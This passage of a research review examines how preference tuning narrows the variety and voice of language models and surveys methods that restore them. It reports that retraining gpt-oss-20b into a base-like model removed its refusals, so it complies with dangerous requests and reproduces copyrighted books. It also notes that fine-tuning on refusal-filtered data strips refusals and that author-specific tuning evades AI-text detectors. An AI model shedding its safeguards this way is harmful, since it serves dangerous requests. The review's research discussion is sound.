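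At high thresholds the mixture tended to end answers too early, and it needs the base model, which companies often keep private. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) trained a single model to do something similar by inserting a marker that makes the next passage more like a base model's. Annotators rated its writing more creative than the ordinary tuned model's in 70.3 per cent of cases.

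### Changing what training rewards

Springer and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of variety during supervised fine-tuning. In pretraining, they put a short annotation before each document, listing details such as its topic, main action and names, so the model learned to write the annotation first and then the document. Fine-tuning taught it to write a good answer to fit a given annotation, but did not change how it generated the annotations. The finished model first generates an annotation, with roughly the variety of its pretraining text, and then writes an answer to fit it.

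For stories, this method closed about 85 per cent of the diversity gap between the ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. Because the experiment used no preference data, the result is strong evidence that narrow fine-tuning examples limit what a model writes about. Adding more examples made ordinary fine-tuned models less diverse but made the annotated ones more diverse. The method has to start in pretraining, so it can't repair an existing model.

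Preference-tuning with DPO usually trains a model on the best and worst answers in a pool. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used the most unusual of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the most typical of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. The training was otherwise ordinary DPO, so any difference in the result comes from the choice of pairs.

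In their first test, a model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. A program gave 1 point to answers in the right format and 0 to all others, so no name was worth more than another. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model. The table averages the results over names, cities and occupations. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the fairer measure, as in the programming test by Shypula and colleagues.

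| Model | Valid answers | Different values, as a share of valid answers | Different values in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 46% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| The same after ordinary DPO | 100% | 9% | about 850 |
| The same after diverse preference optimisation | 100% | 54% | about 5,400 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1% | about 120 |

Ordinary DPO more than doubled the number of valid answers, but they contained fewer different values. The reward came from a program that checked only the format, so a preference for familiar names can't explain the drop. It looks more like the result of GX-Chen and colleagues' number task, in which training dropped one of two equally rewarded answers. But the result depends on how DPO gets its pairs. In the runs shown in the table, the model kept generating new answers to train on, so once its answers became less varied, its training data did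 too. When the researchers collected all the pairs in advance, ordinary DPO gave about 2,000 different values, more than the model had produced before training.

Lanchantin and colleagues also report a 74.6 per cent increase in "story diversity" over DPO, with a 6.4 per cent drop in quality. Both figures measure lists of five keywords for a story title. When the original Llama model wrote one-paragraph stories from the keywords, the stories based on their method's keywords had only about 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and scored about 2 per cent lower for quality.

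Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, used whole stories from a Reddit forum where many people answer the same prompt and readers vote on them. They gave a pair of stories more weight in training if the preferred story was unlike the others for that prompt. Their best model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, was about as diverse as the human stories, and its quality score was similar to GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs' creative writing range* reports a 23 per cent gain in diversity and a 5 per cent loss of quality. Given the line "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the new model's stories included bear princes and underwater settings.

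The contrast with GPT-4o is partly due to the smaller model's training on human stories. But Chung and colleagues also compared their method with ordinary DPO on the same data, and the weighting still increased variety. Preference-tuning therefore doesn't have to reduce a model's variety as much as it usually does.

Later methods train for variety more directly. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) combines a quality reward with a learned measure of whether answers differ in meaning. On five benchmarks of writing and instruction-following, its models scored higher on both novelty and quality than models trained only for quality. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards groups of answers whose meanings differ widely. Slocum and colleagues, who blamed the KL penalty,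 give its two parts separate weights, so that a developer can train for more variety without also tying the model more closely to its starting point.

These gains may be shallower than they look. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that stories still converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening after training meant to preserve diversity, and that the usual measures of wording and meaning miss this. For example, a story about a bear prince and one set underwater could both open mid-conversation and end hopefully.

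Gains on short tasks may also shrink in longer prose. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) altered models' parameters to make their output more inventive. On a test in which models list unrelated words, each model's ten most frequent words initially made up 25.5 per cent of its words on average, and the change cut this share by 10.2 percentage points. In paragraph-length answers, repetition within a model fell by only 5.5 per cent.

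### Fine-tuning on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a way to restore a human voice rather than variety. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. Writers and models received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

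The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to turn the description back into the passage. They excluded from the training data the original passages that the writing task was based on.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

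| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they are. After fine-tuning, trained writers preferred the AI passage for style 74 per cent of the time, or slightly less than 3 to 1, but the published odds ratio was 8.16. The published ratios are roughly the squares of the ordinary odds, so the table's figures for prompted models were converted from them on that basis.

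General readers judged even the prompted models' passages better written slightly more than half the time. As in West and Potts's poetry test, this preference could reinforce the default chatbot style if raters share it.

Fine-tuning also made the text harder to detect. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted models' passages, only one of the 30 from the fine-tuned models, and none of the human ones. A low detector score alone is weak evidence that text is human-like, but readers who compared both imitations with the author's own passage usually judged the fine-tuned model's closer in style.

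The two columns are not perfectly matched, since the prompted passages came from three models and 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones from one model and 30 authors, but this seems unlikely to explain changes this large. GPT-4o had already been preference-tuned, and further supervised fine-tuning gave it a very different voice for a median cost of $81 per author, including generating 100,000 words. Further training can evidently replace the default chatbot voice, though the experiment doesn't show which training stage created it.

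### Turning a chat model back into a base model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open model that reasons before it answers, but not the base model behind it. Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech who also worked at Meta, tried to recover the base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), he reasoned that the released model still had most of its pretrained knowledge and might need only a small adjustment. He trained an add-on, with 0.3 per cent as many parameters as the model, on about 20,000 ordinary web documents without any chat format.

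The new model continues text instead of answering it. In one sample that Morris published in *gpt-oss-20b-base* (under the username jxm), the model follows a question about the capital of France with more quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound. GPT-3 continued the request about the moon landing in much the same way. The new model also complies with dangerous requests that the original would refuse, and it reproduced passages from three of the six books that Morris tried.

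Morris claims to have recovered the base model's probabilities for text "with some error", but not its original parameters. Outsiders can't measure that error without the original base model. Some of the tuning clearly remains, because the model sometimes responds like a polite chatbot again when a prompt looks like a conversation between a human and an assistant. It can also still reason, though less well, when given its old chat template.

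Experiments on other models suggest that this is normal. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models in one direction and then back again. Afterward, the models still gave the first round's examples a higher probability than the base model had, and the effect generally grew with the amount of training in that round. Some critics also suspect that OpenAI trained gpt-oss heavily on text written by other models. If so, even a perfect recovery of the base model by Morris might not have produced a model that writes much like a person.

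Morris published samples but no measurements of their variety or how human they sounded. The closest measurements come from Xu and colleagues, whose chat models also produced text that scored as more human on detectors after fine-tuning on ordinary web text.

Developers who have the base model can avoid this guesswork. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) describes training a base model further on creative writing, then adding the difference in parameters between the original tuned model and the original base model so that it can follow instructions. A scaling factor controls how much of the difference is added.

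Morris's model lost its refusals as a side effect of learning to continue web pages. The same retraining can produce both a natural voice and an absence of refusals, which may be one reason some users associate the two. But Chakrabarty and colleagues gave GPT-4o a new voice without trying to remove its refusals. The original Dolphin and other models fine-tuned on data filtered to remove refusals use the same basic technique as the author-specific models, but their examples come from OpenAI's models instead of novelists. For style, the source of the examples probably matters more than whether they include refusals.

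### Variety and voice as separate problems

Methods that restore variety don't necessarily make a model sound human. Zhang and colleagues also had models play people whom a persuader asks to donate to a charity, and compared the results with real conversations. Verbalized sampling brought the donations and the variety of wording closer to the human participants', but the models' language was still more complex. In the test of mixed base and tuned models, raters judged quality, variety and creativity, but not whether a person might have written the answers.

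Author-specific tuning has the opposite limitation, because its test didn't measure variety. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage, so we don't know whether it would write the same scene differently if asked again. It might repeat itself even more than GPT-4o does, because it was tuned to sound like a single writer. Together, the 30 models offer 30 voices, but that variety comes from having many models. Persona prompts and suppressing an internal style direction also made text seem more human to readers or detectors, but those tests didn't measure variety either.

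Chung and colleagues' method may come closest to bringing back both variety and a human voice, because it trains models on stories by many different people and gives extra weight to the unusual ones. They evaluated the models' stories for variety and quality. Researchers could test whether these stories also sound human by mixing them with people's stories from the same Reddit forum and giving them to experienced readers like those who recognised GPT-4o's articles.
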